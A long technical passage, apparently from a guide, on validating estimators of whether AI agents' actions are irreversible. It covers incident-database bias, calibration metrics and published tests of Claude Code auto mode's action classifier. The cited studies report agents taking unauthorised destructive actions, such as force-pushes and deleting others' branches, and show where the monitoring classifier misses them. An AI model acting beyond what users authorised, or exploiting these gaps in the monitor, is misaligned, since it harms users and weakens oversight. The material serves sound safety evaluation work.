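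Each stage favours some kinds of action over others. Suppose agents cause 200 irreversible deletions and 500 irreversible disclosures in a year, and an estimator catches 90% of the deletions but only 30% of the disclosures. Suppose also that 20% of the deletions become public, compared with 2% of the disclosures, because companies notice missing data quickly.

| | Deletions | Disclosures | Total | Recall |
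|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All irreversible actions | 200 | 500 | 700 | 47% |
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 10 | 50 | 78% |

The estimator catches 39 of the 50 recorded incidents (78%) but only 330 of all 700 irreversible actions (47%). A larger database with the same bias would still give 78%.

Catalogues of real incidents show a similar imbalance, though nobody knows how much of it comes from which incidents get reported. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues found, 32 involved data loss and 10 involved disclosure. Among 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, disclosure was the most common type, with 44 cases. Researchers look for disclosures, whereas a company may never learn that an outsider has read a file.

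Several studies describe biases in general AI incident databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database relies on media reports, which favour surprising or controversial events, and receives only a very small fraction even of those. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) finds that they favour sudden, visible harm over harm that builds up slowly. Delayed losses, such as those from shortening how long a company keeps its backups, would therefore be easy to overlook.

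Reporting also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public attention to AI raises the number of reports, while individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. A fall in recorded incidents after a company installs an estimator is therefore weak evidence that the estimator works.

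Catalogues of agent incidents also need filtering. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 records, many of which describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone. In 336 of the records, an agent built on generative AI took the action, and only 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. That share depends heavily on who publishes the reports, rising to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded.

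Selection can also make an estimator look worse than it is. If a company already uses the estimator to block actions, the irreversible actions it catches never become incidents, so the company's incident records contain mostly its misses. A replay on those records could show recall near zero for an estimator that stops 95% of irreversible actions. Replaying incidents from companies that don't use the estimator, or anything much like it, avoids this problem.

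### Estimating how many incidents nobody recorded

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method, called *capture-recapture*, can estimate unrecorded incidents from two lists. If one source has *n*₁ incidents, another has *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, a standard estimate of the total is

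$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1$$

With 40 incidents in one source, 30 in the other and 12 in both, the estimated total is 41 × 31 / 13 − 1, or about 97. The two sources contain 58 different incidents, so about 39 are missing from both. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the 95% interval for the total is about 65 to 129.

The main assumption in estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two sources is that appearing in one source makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. AI incident databases violate this assumption because they draw on the same news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* used three public repositories, which all rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. A well-publicised incident tends to appear in every database, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

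The next table shows how large this error can be if there are 200 real incidents, the press covered 81 of them, and the sources are independent within each column.

| | Covered by the press | Not covered | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real incidents | 81 | 119 | 200 |
| In the first source | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| In the second source | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Expected in both | 12 | 0.1 | 12.1 |

The sources have the same sizes and nearly the same overlap as before, so the estimate is again about 97, less than half the true number. It would still be about 97 with 919 uncovered incidents and 1,000 in total, because almost none of them would appear in both lists. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn that the number of events nobody disclosed cannot be inferred from the duplicates in their registry, where 602 candidates became 487 records. With databases like these, a validator should treat 97 as a rough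 lower estimate.

Poor matching instead makes the estimate too high. If the two sources describe the same deletion under different company names and dates, the validator may count it as two incidents. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 97 to 126, so someone should check possible matches by hand.

A company studying its own agents can avoid the shared-news problem by using a random sample of reviewed actions as one of the two lists and, for example, its support tickets as the other. Because the sample is random, an incident with a ticket is no more likely to be in it than one that nobody reported. The estimate is then sound if reviewers recognise the irreversible actions in the sample. However, at a base rate of 0.8%, they would have to review about 5,000 actions to find 40 irreversible ones.

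## Checking calibration with few or missing outcomes

An estimator can flag the right actions but give them the wrong probabilities. Those probabilities matter when a company weighs misses against false alarms. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag every action with more than a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of being irreversible. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to phishing emails using Jev, a commercial *decision model* that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev's top answer was right for about 98% of the emails. However, it gave nearly all the legitimate ones more than a 4.8% chance of being phishing, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, although only about half were attacks.

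### Scores that are not probabilities

Some scores between 0 and 1 are not meant as probabilities. In POLAR, the score comes from what a human curator declared about each tool. Kang and colleagues use five kinds of declaration. Here, *w* is the curator's confidence in the declaration and *l* is the assigned loss.

| Declaration | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | *w* |
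| The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the action at a loss | *w*(1 − *l*) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action reaches an outside recipient | 0 |

The earlier score of 0.81 came from 90% confidence in a remedy that loses 10%, but complete confidence in one that loses 19% would give the same score. If the recovery boundary requires full restoration, neither remedy meets it. Scoring a chain of inverses by its lowest score also ignores how each added step raises the chance of failure. If each of three inverses independently works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 73% of the time, but its score is still 0.90.

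The 979 plans that POLAR approved in one set of runs had only four different scores: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. Kang and colleagues never carried out the inverses, so they have no observed outcomes to compare with these scores.

The precedence score of Grinsztajn and colleagues is a probability, but of a different event. Take a random visit to the old state and a random visit to the new state from the same run. The score is the probability that the visit to the old state came later. Their theorem relates this score to the true chance of return under the policy π that the agent follows:

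$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\varphi_\pi(s,a)$$

The left side is the precedence score and the right side is half the chance of return. The half is there because an agent that goes back and forth visits the two states in both orders about equally often. Suppose an agent opens and closes a file 100 times. Pairing each of the 100 "open" moments with each of the 100 "closed" ones gives 10,000 pairs, and "open" comes later in 4,950 of them. Closing the file therefore scores 0.495, although the agent could always reopen it. Reading the score as the chance of undoing the action would make closing a file seem irreversible about half the time.

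The theorem is informative only for scores below 0.5, because a score of 0.5 already allows any chance of return up to 100%. Even a score of 1 doesn't guarantee reversibility. Suppose every run starts with a volume already deleted, and the agent restores it in one run in ten, which ends the run. Whenever both states occur in a run, the restored one comes later, so deletion scores 1. But an agent that deleted the volume and then followed the same policy would get it back only 10% of the time.

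Xie and colleagues trained their classifier directly on states labeled reversible or irreversible, so its output can more plausibly be read as a probability. The output still depends on how common irreversible states were in the training data.

### Mapping scores to probabilities

If a score takes only a few values, a validator can measure how often recovery succeeds at each one. For example, a team could run undo trials on 100 plans that POLAR scored 0.81. If 97 recoveries met the recovery boundary, the team would replace 0.81 with 97%. The same method works for Waghmare and Sufi's registry, whose five classes have no probabilities attached.

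For scores that vary continuously, a common method is *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *c*, to labelled examples:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+c)}}$$

Here *x* is the raw score and *p* is the probability that the action is irreversible. If *a* = −10 and *c* = 1, a precedence score of 0.5 becomes 2% and a score of 0.05 becomes 62%. The curve never changes the order of the actions, so it can't repair an estimator that ranks them badly.

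A calibration curve with two parameters can be fitted to little data if both outcomes are common. *LProp* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language-model agents, fitted such curves to between 103 and 123 examples and froze them before the final test. But 120 agent actions chosen at random would include only about one irreversible action, which is far too few to fit a curve.

Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, tested Jev and the open model LAYA on decisions that agents make, such as whether a retrieved passage is relevant. Platt scaling fitted to half of the relevance cases reduced average calibration error on the other half from 0.22 to 0.027 for LAYA, but only from 0.21 to 0.10 for Jev.

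Li also chose thresholds on half of the data to miss 5% of positive cases, but the miss rate on the other half exceeded 5% in about half of the random splits. For tasks with 100 to 200 positive cases, the 95th percentile of the miss rate across splits ranged from 10% to 17%. Li concludes that promising a 5% miss rate requires several hundred positive cases or a conservative margin. At a base rate of 0.8%, finding that many by random sampling would take tens of thousands of samples, so a validator can fit the curve on a test set with many irreversible actions and then correct for the base rate.

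A calibration curve fitted to one kind of action may not suit another. Sharma and colleagues found that the same model could be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another. Deletions, payments and messages may therefore need separate curves, which leaves even fewer irreversible actions for fitting each one.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, a validator groups actions by their stated probability of being irreversible and compares each group's average probability with the share of its actions that turned out to be irreversible. The table shows this comparison for an invented estimator and 10,000 actions.

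| Stated probability | Actions | Irreversible | Observed share | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 9,700 | 20 | 0.2% | 0 points |
| 20% | 250 | 40 | 16% | 4 points |
| 90% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 50 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Here, two points lie on or near it, and the third is far below it.

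The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert q_k-p_k\rvert$$

Group *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* actions, an average stated probability *p*ₖ and an observed irreversible share *q*ₖ. In the example, the ECE is only 0.35 percentage points because 97% of the actions are in the easy group. But the actions the estimator rates most dangerous are irreversible less than half as often as it predicts.

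The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an irreversible action and 0 for a reversible one. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives its standard decomposition:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-q_k)^2-\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(q_k-b)^2+b(1-b)$$

Here *b* is the base rate. The first term penalises poor calibration, the second rewards separating risky actions from safe ones, and the third depends only on the base rate. In the example, the Brier score is 0.00129 − 0.00138 + 0.00794 = 0.00785. An estimator that gave every action 0.8% would score 0.00794, so the calibration errors cancel nearly all the benefit of separating the groups. Without that comparison, 0.00785 would look excellent. The 50 actions rated 90% account for about 97% of the calibration penalty, because squaring gives large gaps more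 weight.

Averages over several tasks can also mislead. Li reports similar average errors for LAYA and Jev on one group of tasks, 0.158 and 0.143. Jev's figure came mostly from one task, choosing which model should handle a request, where its error was 0.477. On the same group of tasks, 26% of the answers LAYA gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

ECE is also unstable. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) notes that tiny changes in the predictions can change it greatly. If an estimator gives 100 actions a probability of exactly 50% and half are irreversible, its ECE is 0. If it instead gives the irreversible ones 50.1% and the others 49.9%, and the boundary between two groups is at 50%, the ECE rises to 49.9 points.

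Even a perfectly calibrated estimator shows some calibration error by chance. To allow for this, Sharma and colleagues simulate outcomes from a model's own stated probabilities 200 times and calculate the ECE each time. The average is the ECE expected from chance alone. With 500 items, this average ranged from 0.2 to 4.9 points depending on the question and model, so a raw ECE that chance could explain in one test could indicate miscalibration in another.

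A validator should report the rate of irreversible actions separately for each group, with a confidence interval. For the group rated 90% likely to be irreversible, 20 irreversible actions out of 50 give a 95% interval of 26% to 55%, which rules out 90%. If the group had only five actions and four were irreversible, the interval would be 28% to 99.5%, which is consistent with both 90% and 50%.

### Correcting for a different base rate

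An estimator calibrated on a test set where half the actions are irreversible will give probabilities that are far too high in ordinary use. The correction uses odds, the probability that an action is irreversible divided by the probability that it isn't:

$$\text{odds in use}=\text{odds in the test}\times\frac{b_{\text{use}}/(1-b_{\text{use}})}{b_{\text{test}}/(1-b_{\text{test}})}$$

A stated probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The test set's base rate of 50% gives odds of 1, and a base rate of 0.8% gives odds of 0.008/0.992, or about 0.0081. Correcting for the lower base rate therefore multiplies the stated odds by about 0.0081, which gives odds of about 0.073, or a probability of about 7%.

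| Probability on the balanced test set | Probability at a base rate of 0.8% |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 7% |
| 99% | 44% |
| 99.9% | 89% |

The result also depends on how well the validator knows the base rate. As in the earlier examples, the true rate could be 0.34% if the classifier behind the 0.8% figure raised false alarms, or 1.6% if it missed cases. A stated 90% would then correspond to an actual probability of 3% or 13%, respectively.

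The correction assumes that the share of irreversible actions getting each score is the same in the balanced test and in use, and likewise for reversible actions. Suppose that in the balanced test, 45% of irreversible actions and 5% of reversible ones get a score of 90%. The next table shows what this score would mean in use if either share changed.

| Irreversible actions in use that score 90% | Reversible actions in use that score 90% | True probability |
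|---:|---:|---:|
| 45% | 5% | 7% |
| 45% | 0.2% | 64% |
| 9% | 5% | 1.4% |

The 64% case could arise if the test used difficult matched controls, while most reversible actions in deployment are simple file reads, which rarely get a high score. The 1.4% case could arise if the test contained mostly deletions, while most irreversible actions in deployment are emails, which the estimator rarely identifies as irreversible. A validator can check the assumption by labelling a random sample of the agent's own actions that score near 90%.

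Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of changing the base rate on a different question, whether a customer was angry. They resampled the same messages so that 20%, 50% or 80% were from angry customers. Jev's average stated probability was 23%, 50% and 77%, close to the true shares. It needed no correction because its answers were already nearly certain and always right. The English version of LAYA averaged 14%, 26% and 36%. Resampling keeps the messages of each kind the same, so the experiment could not show what happens when the messages themselves change. It also did not test base rates near 0.8%.

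### Bounds for unresolved outcomes

When a recovery attempt fails, it can remain unclear whether the action was irreversible. Suppose an estimator gave 200 actions a probability of irreversibility near 20%. Staff recovered 150, reviewers established that 20 were irreversible, and 30 remain unresolved. The irreversible share is then between 10% (20 of 200, if all 30 are reversible) and 25% (50 of 200, if none are). The estimate of 20% falls within this range, so the outcomes don't contradict it.

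| Treatment of the 30 unresolved actions | Irreversible share | Apparent error of the stated 20% |
|---|---:|---|
| Count all as reversible | 10% | 10 points too high |
| Leave them out | 11.8% | 8.2 points too high |
| Count all as irreversible | 25% | 5 points too low |

Leaving out unresolved actions gives the right answer only if they are irreversible as often as resolved ones. They are probably irreversible more often, because easy recoveries succeed first and the hard cases remain. The bounds need no such assumption, but they do not include sampling error. Adding 95% confidence limits at both ends widens the range for similar actions from 10–25% to about 6–32%.

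During follow-up, each new recovery lowers the upper bound, and each proof that no recovery route exists raises the lower one. Suppose that a month later, staff have found recovery routes for 12 of the 30 and ruled out every route for three. The irreversible share is then between 23 and 38 of 200, or 11.5% to 19%. The stated 20% now looks slightly too high, though the difference is well within sampling error.

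Waiting longer doesn't settle whether an action is reversible unless someone keeps trying to reverse it. The recovery boundary's deadline also applies. If the deadline is seven days, a restore on day 20 changes the label only if it shows a method that would have worked within seven days. When comparing groups, the validator should follow every action for the same length of time, because otherwise last week's actions will have more unresolved labels than last year's.

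### Recent tests of stated probabilities

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested whether 22 decision models and two general language models could match an agent's proposed action to rules such as "permanently deletes data". Each model returned a probability for each rule, but Beno scored only whether that probability reached 0.5. The study therefore does not measure calibration, as Beno acknowledges.

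The results are still useful for judging rule wording. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised Jev 1.14's recall from 89.3% to 98.2% and reduced the share of harmless actions it would have interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. These figures measure how well it recognizes hazardous properties in synthetic commands, and some actions with those properties, such as replacing a file's content, can be reversible.

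Beno also left out 373 of the 25,484 labels in the main test because they were unknown or excluded. That is 1.5% of the labels, but the test had just 1,610 positives. If all 373 were positives that Jev 1.14 missed, its recall would be 80%, not 98.2%.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked 17 fast models and one reasoning model to choose an agent's next action, and found calibration errors from 2.6% to 26.6%. The models' probabilities describe whether an action is correct, not whether it can be undone. For example, an agent can be 99% sure, and right, that the next step is to email an invoice, even though sending it is irreversible.

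*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) asked agents for the probability that they should complete a task, since some tasks were blocked. Its Brier and ECE comparisons on one benchmark used 46 tasks, which would leave fewer than five in each of ten equal groups. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) uses "calibration" to mean choosing the right class of action and does not evaluate probabilities.

The closest evidence is in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026). One of its six datasets, ATBench, contains recorded agent runs labelled safe or unsafe. The table gives results for 250 test runs, 47.6% of them unsafe. AUC is the chance that a random unsafe run scores higher than a random safe one.

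| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.768 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.230 | 0.232 | 0.842 |
| Kev-0.8B, as released | 0.255 | 0.303 | 0.457 |
| Kev-0.8B, after further training | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.938 |

GPT-6-Luna ranked the runs better than Jev did, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Assigning every run a probability of 47.6% would give a Brier score of 0.249, better than the released Kev model's score. Kev's figures improved after further training, but that training included examples from the same dataset, so it may not do as well on a new kind of run. Jev was also well calibrated on some data but not on others, with an ECE of 0.034 on prompts labelled for harm and 0.290 on a test of matching scientific papers to queries.

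Messoudi and Mansar also tested Learn Then Test, a method that sets a threshold without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. It limits the share of dangerous cases among those the model lets through. It accepts a threshold only if a separate labelled sample contains so few dangerous cases below it that this result would be unlikely if the true share were above the limit. Simpler methods exceeded the limit in about half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for Learn Then Test.

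The lowest limit tested was 5%, which is too loose for reversibility. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, letting every action through already meets it. With the same 10% chance of wrongly accepting a threshold, a 5% limit requires at least 45 labelled actions below the threshold, none of them irreversible, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 2,302. The sample must also come from the same mix of actions that the agent takes in deployment.

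### Which labels support which claims

None of these studies compares stated probabilities of irreversibility with the results of recovery attempts. A team can make this comparison using the labels from earlier sections, but each source of labels supports a different claim.

| Source of labels | Calibration claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Simulated environments | The probabilities match computed ones for each planted mechanism, at the frequencies the designer chose |
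| Undo trials | In systems that testers can copy, the irreversible share is no higher than the share of recoveries that failed |
| Expert panels | The probabilities match how often the panel answers "irreversible" |
| Incident replays | None, because the validator chose the numbers of incidents and controls; a replay can test only whether incidents score higher |
| A random sample of the agent's own actions, with follow-up | The probabilities match outcomes in ordinary use, within the bounds left by unresolved cases |

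Simulations can also test whether an estimator is uncertain when it should be. Sharma and colleagues removed a line from customer messages so that two priority levels fitted equally well, and Jev still gave its preferred level an average of 89%. A tester could similarly hide whether a file has a backup. If half the files have one and there is no other way to recover them, a calibrated estimator should give each deletion about a 50% chance of being irreversible.

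Panel errors distort calibration most at low probabilities. The panel in the earlier example recognises 90% of irreversible actions and mislabels 1% of reversible ones. If an estimator correctly gives a group of actions a 0.2% chance of being irreversible, the panel will label about 1.2% of them irreversible, and the estimator will appear to understate the risk sixfold. In a group correctly rated 90%, the panel will label about 81% irreversible, so the same estimator will appear to overstate the risk.

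A random sample of the agent's own actions avoids the artificial frequencies of tests and replays, but it contains few high-scoring actions. The validator can label more of these and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Labels for actions that the estimator blocked have to come from undo trials or panels.

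## Combining the results into one claim

The most complete public record for a program of this kind covers the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a second model that judges the agent's actions. Tests published in 2026 measured miss rates of 5.7%, 11%, 17% and 81%. All four figures can be right because each test used different cases. A team that has tested its own estimator in several ways must likewise use several recall figures to make one decision about what the agent may do on its own.

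### What the classifier judges

The classifier's decisions depend on authorisation as well as danger, so it is not purely a reversibility estimator. According to Anthropic's configuration reference, its hard rules apply whatever the user wants, but the user can permit the destructive actions covered by its soft rules. If a user writes "force-push this branch", the classifier should allow the force-push because the user has authorised it. A reversibility estimator should still flag the command if nobody could recover the dropped commits.

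The opposite also happens. In an example from Anthropic's engineering article, a user asks the agent to cancel a job, and the agent picks the one with the most similar name. The classifier blocks this whether or not anyone could restart the job, because it may belong to someone else.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test for authorisation separately. Each of its 50 scenarios puts one operation, such as a refund, in two contexts that permit it and two that forbid it, so a program that blocks every refund gets half the answers wrong. Qwen3Guard, a model that screens for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations in the test set. Someone validating a reversibility estimator can adapt this design by keeping the command and the user's permission fixed and changing only whether a backup exists. If the estimator's answers change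 with the permission but not with the backup, it is not predicting reversibility.

### The March 2026 evaluation

The classifier has two stages, and Anthropic measured both. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged and releases most of it.

| Test set | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
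| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real dangerous actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The 17% (about nine misses) has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. For the synthetic set, the interval is about 4% to 7%. The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

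A better explanation is that the two sets test different judgements. Sending secrets to an unknown address is wrong under almost any request, so the classifier rarely has to work out what the user wanted. The real cases often depend on what the user wanted, and in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged whether the user had consented to the action rather than how dangerous it was. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), which does not authorise a force-push.

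If Anthropic examined all nine misses, the classifier detected the danger in at least five of them, and therefore in at least 48 of the 52 overall, or 92%. This figure does not measure its recall for irreversible actions, because some dangerous actions can be undone.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. As in incident records, subtle cases are probably underrepresented, which would make the true miss rate higher than 17%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so the classifier may do worse on new cases.

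### Planted commands

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study that produced more than a thousand dangerous cases without any damage. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
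|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The comparison is stronger evidence than either percentage alone, because the testers and the classifier faced the same commands. If either could have blocked a command, 943 (89.6%) would have been stopped, barely more than by the classifier alone. But this result applies to people who approve prompts as a routine. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

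Many airports plant dangerous cases too, because real weapons rarely turn up in baggage. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a weapon to the picture of a passenger's belongings and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport caught 88% of these images. However, ratings by the airport's screeners suggest that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. The 88% may therefore not apply to real weapons.

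Planted commands can also look out of place. If an agent is correcting a web page and proposes deleting a database, a classifier may block the command because it is unrelated to the task. A validator can reduce this problem by planting commands that agents proposed in similar sessions.

The August study has other limits:

- The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what.
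- The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% does not apply to doubtful ones.
- Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. With 1,053 different ones, the 95% interval for the classifier would be about 87% to 91%. If it used only 20, the result would be much less certain.

For a reversibility estimator, the validator should also plant reversible twins, and take the labels from undo trials or a panel.

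Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June. A model graded the severity of any harm and, on a separate scale, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests auto mode helps in real work, but the two groups may have had different users and tasks, and flagged sessions are not a random sample.

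### Why one test found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports an independent stress test of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, extent or level of risk was not. The requests were to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services and clear out old build files.

According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions. Among the 160 actions that the classifier itself judged, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and raised false alarms on 32% of the authorised ones.

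Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their workload, which deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. For example, a user's old branch might sit next to a colleague's, and the command to delete either would look the same. The miss rate fell from 94% for the narrowest actions to 78% for the broadest, which suggests that the classifier responded more to the scale of an action than to whether its target was authorised.

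Medical researchers call this dependence on the mix of cases the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test's errors occur mainly in people close to the cutoff for the disease. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, because most people at the clinic are either clearly pregnant or clearly not.

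The effect can be large enough to explain most of the published range. Suppose a classifier misses 7% of clear-cut cases and 81% of borderline ones.

| Borderline share of the test cases | Measured miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 11% |
| 14% | 17% |
| 100% | 81% |

These shares are invented, and changes to the classifier between March and August may account for some of the real difference. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Shall We Approve?* by running one configuration of auto mode on two benchmarks. On 682 general coding tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command also destroyed a file, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. Auto mode thus prevented about a quarter of the harm on the first benchmark and an eighth on the second.

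The second benchmark is hard because the same build command can delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another. Wu and colleagues also built an approver that first runs each command in a disposable copy and reads a report of the effects. It blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of their harmless twins. Without the report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the twins.

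### Building the evidence table

Because the mix of cases matters so much, a validator should keep the results of different tests apart. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before looking at any results, list every type of irreversible action that the agent could take with its current tools and permissions.
2. Give each test of each type its own row, with the source, the count, the interval and the main bias.
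3. Do not pool the counts from different sources.
4. For each type, base the claim on the weakest relevant result.
5. Enter "never tested" for every type that has no result.

Here is such a table for an invented estimator at a company whose agent manages files, encryption keys, email and payments. It counts only cases that the reference labels as irreversible.

| Type | Source | Flagged | 95% interval for recall | Main bias |
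|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Deleting data that has no backup | Undo trials | 56 of 60 (93%) | 84% to 98% | Covers only systems that testers can copy |
| Deleting data that has no backup | Incident replay | 12 of 15 (80%) | 52% to 96% | Includes only losses that somebody reported |
| Replacing an encryption key without saving the old one | Simulation | 45 of 50 (90%) | 78% to 97% | One designer wrote all the recovery routes |
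| Emailing a confidential file to an outsider | Expert panel | 16 of 25 (64%) | 43% to 82% | The panel may have mislabelled some emails |
| Paying someone who will not return the money | Never tested | – | 0% to 100% | Unknown |

Pooling the rows would give 129 of 150, or 86%, with an interval of 79% to 91%. The pooled percentage depends on how many cases of each type the validator tested. With 250 emails instead of 25 and the same recall on each type, it would fall to 73%, even though the estimator was the same. The pooled interval is also misleadingly narrow, because it covers neither the biases nor the payments.

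A result is relevant if it concerns the same type of action, the same recovery boundary and the current version of the estimator, and if the agent could meet similar cases. For deletions, the weakest relevant result is the 80% from the replay. Its interval overlaps with that of the undo trials, so the lower figure may be due to chance. The validator can test this by replaying more incidents, but should not claim 93% before doing so.

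Under this rule, a team that runs hard tests ends up with a weaker claim than one that avoids them. The "never tested" rows reduce this problem by showing which types a team skipped entirely, but they don't show whether it tested only easy cases within a type, so each row should also describe how difficult its cases were. Writing down the criteria for relevance before seeing any scores makes it harder for a validator to dismiss a bad result as irrelevant. By these criteria, a company whose staff often give vague instructions could not ignore the 81% result when judging how well auto mode enforces permissions.

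False alarms need their own rows. Suppose the estimator flagged 48 of 2,000 randomly chosen reversible actions, or 2.4%, with an interval of 1.8% to 3.2%. The evidence would then justify this sentence:

> At its current threshold and under the stated recovery boundary, the estimator flagged 80% of irreversible deletions in its weakest test (12 of 15; 95% interval 52% to 96%), 90% of irreversible key replacements in simulation (45 of 50; 78% to 97%) and 64% of the emails that a panel judged irreversible (16 of 25; 43% to 82%). It also falsely flagged 2.4% of ordinary reversible actions (1.8% to 3.2%). Nobody has tested it on payments.

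The company could reasonably require a person's approval for every payment and every email to an outsider, whatever the estimator predicts. It should not quote one overall recall figure, because if payments made up 10% of its irreversible actions, the unknown recall on payments alone would leave overall recall uncertain by ten percentage points.

The same rules support a more modest claim about auto mode. In March 2026, it blocked 43 of 52 dangerous actions that people at Anthropic had noticed (83%; 95% interval 70% to 91%). In a later test with ambiguous requests, it blocked 27 of 142 unauthorised actions (19%; 13% to 26%). Neither test measured its recall for irreversible actions.

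### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs *M*, a false alarm costs *A*, and *p* is the probability that an action is irreversible. Letting the action through has an expected cost of *pM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{A}{A+M}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives the threshold of 1 in 21 used earlier. It requires calibrated probabilities. If an estimator lacks them but has several settings, the team can compare the total harm from misses and false alarms at each setting.

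As an example, the next table applies the March error rates for the two stages of Anthropic's classifier to 10,000 actions, assuming that 0.8% are dangerous.

| Setting | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 5 | 843 |
| Both stages | 14 | 40 |

The second stage adds about eight misses and removes about 800 false alarms, so it is worth having unless a miss is more than about 97 times as bad as a false alarm. If 8% of actions were dangerous, the break-even ratio would be only about 9. The figure of 97 is uncertain because it depends on the five or six of the 52 real cases that the first stage caught and the second released. Sampling error alone would allow a ratio from about 50 to 300.

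How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what happens after a block. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds a safer way to continue, so a false alarm often causes only one retry. It is much more disruptive if every block wakes an engineer.

Misses also vary in how much harm they do. Losing a customer database is far worse than losing a file that took an hour to write, so a team may want a lower threshold for database deletions than for file deletions. It should then measure recall again on cases it didn't use to choose the thresholds.

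### When to test again

A row in the evidence table is valid only for the system the validator tested. The following changes can make the row out of date.

| Change | What it can affect | What to do |
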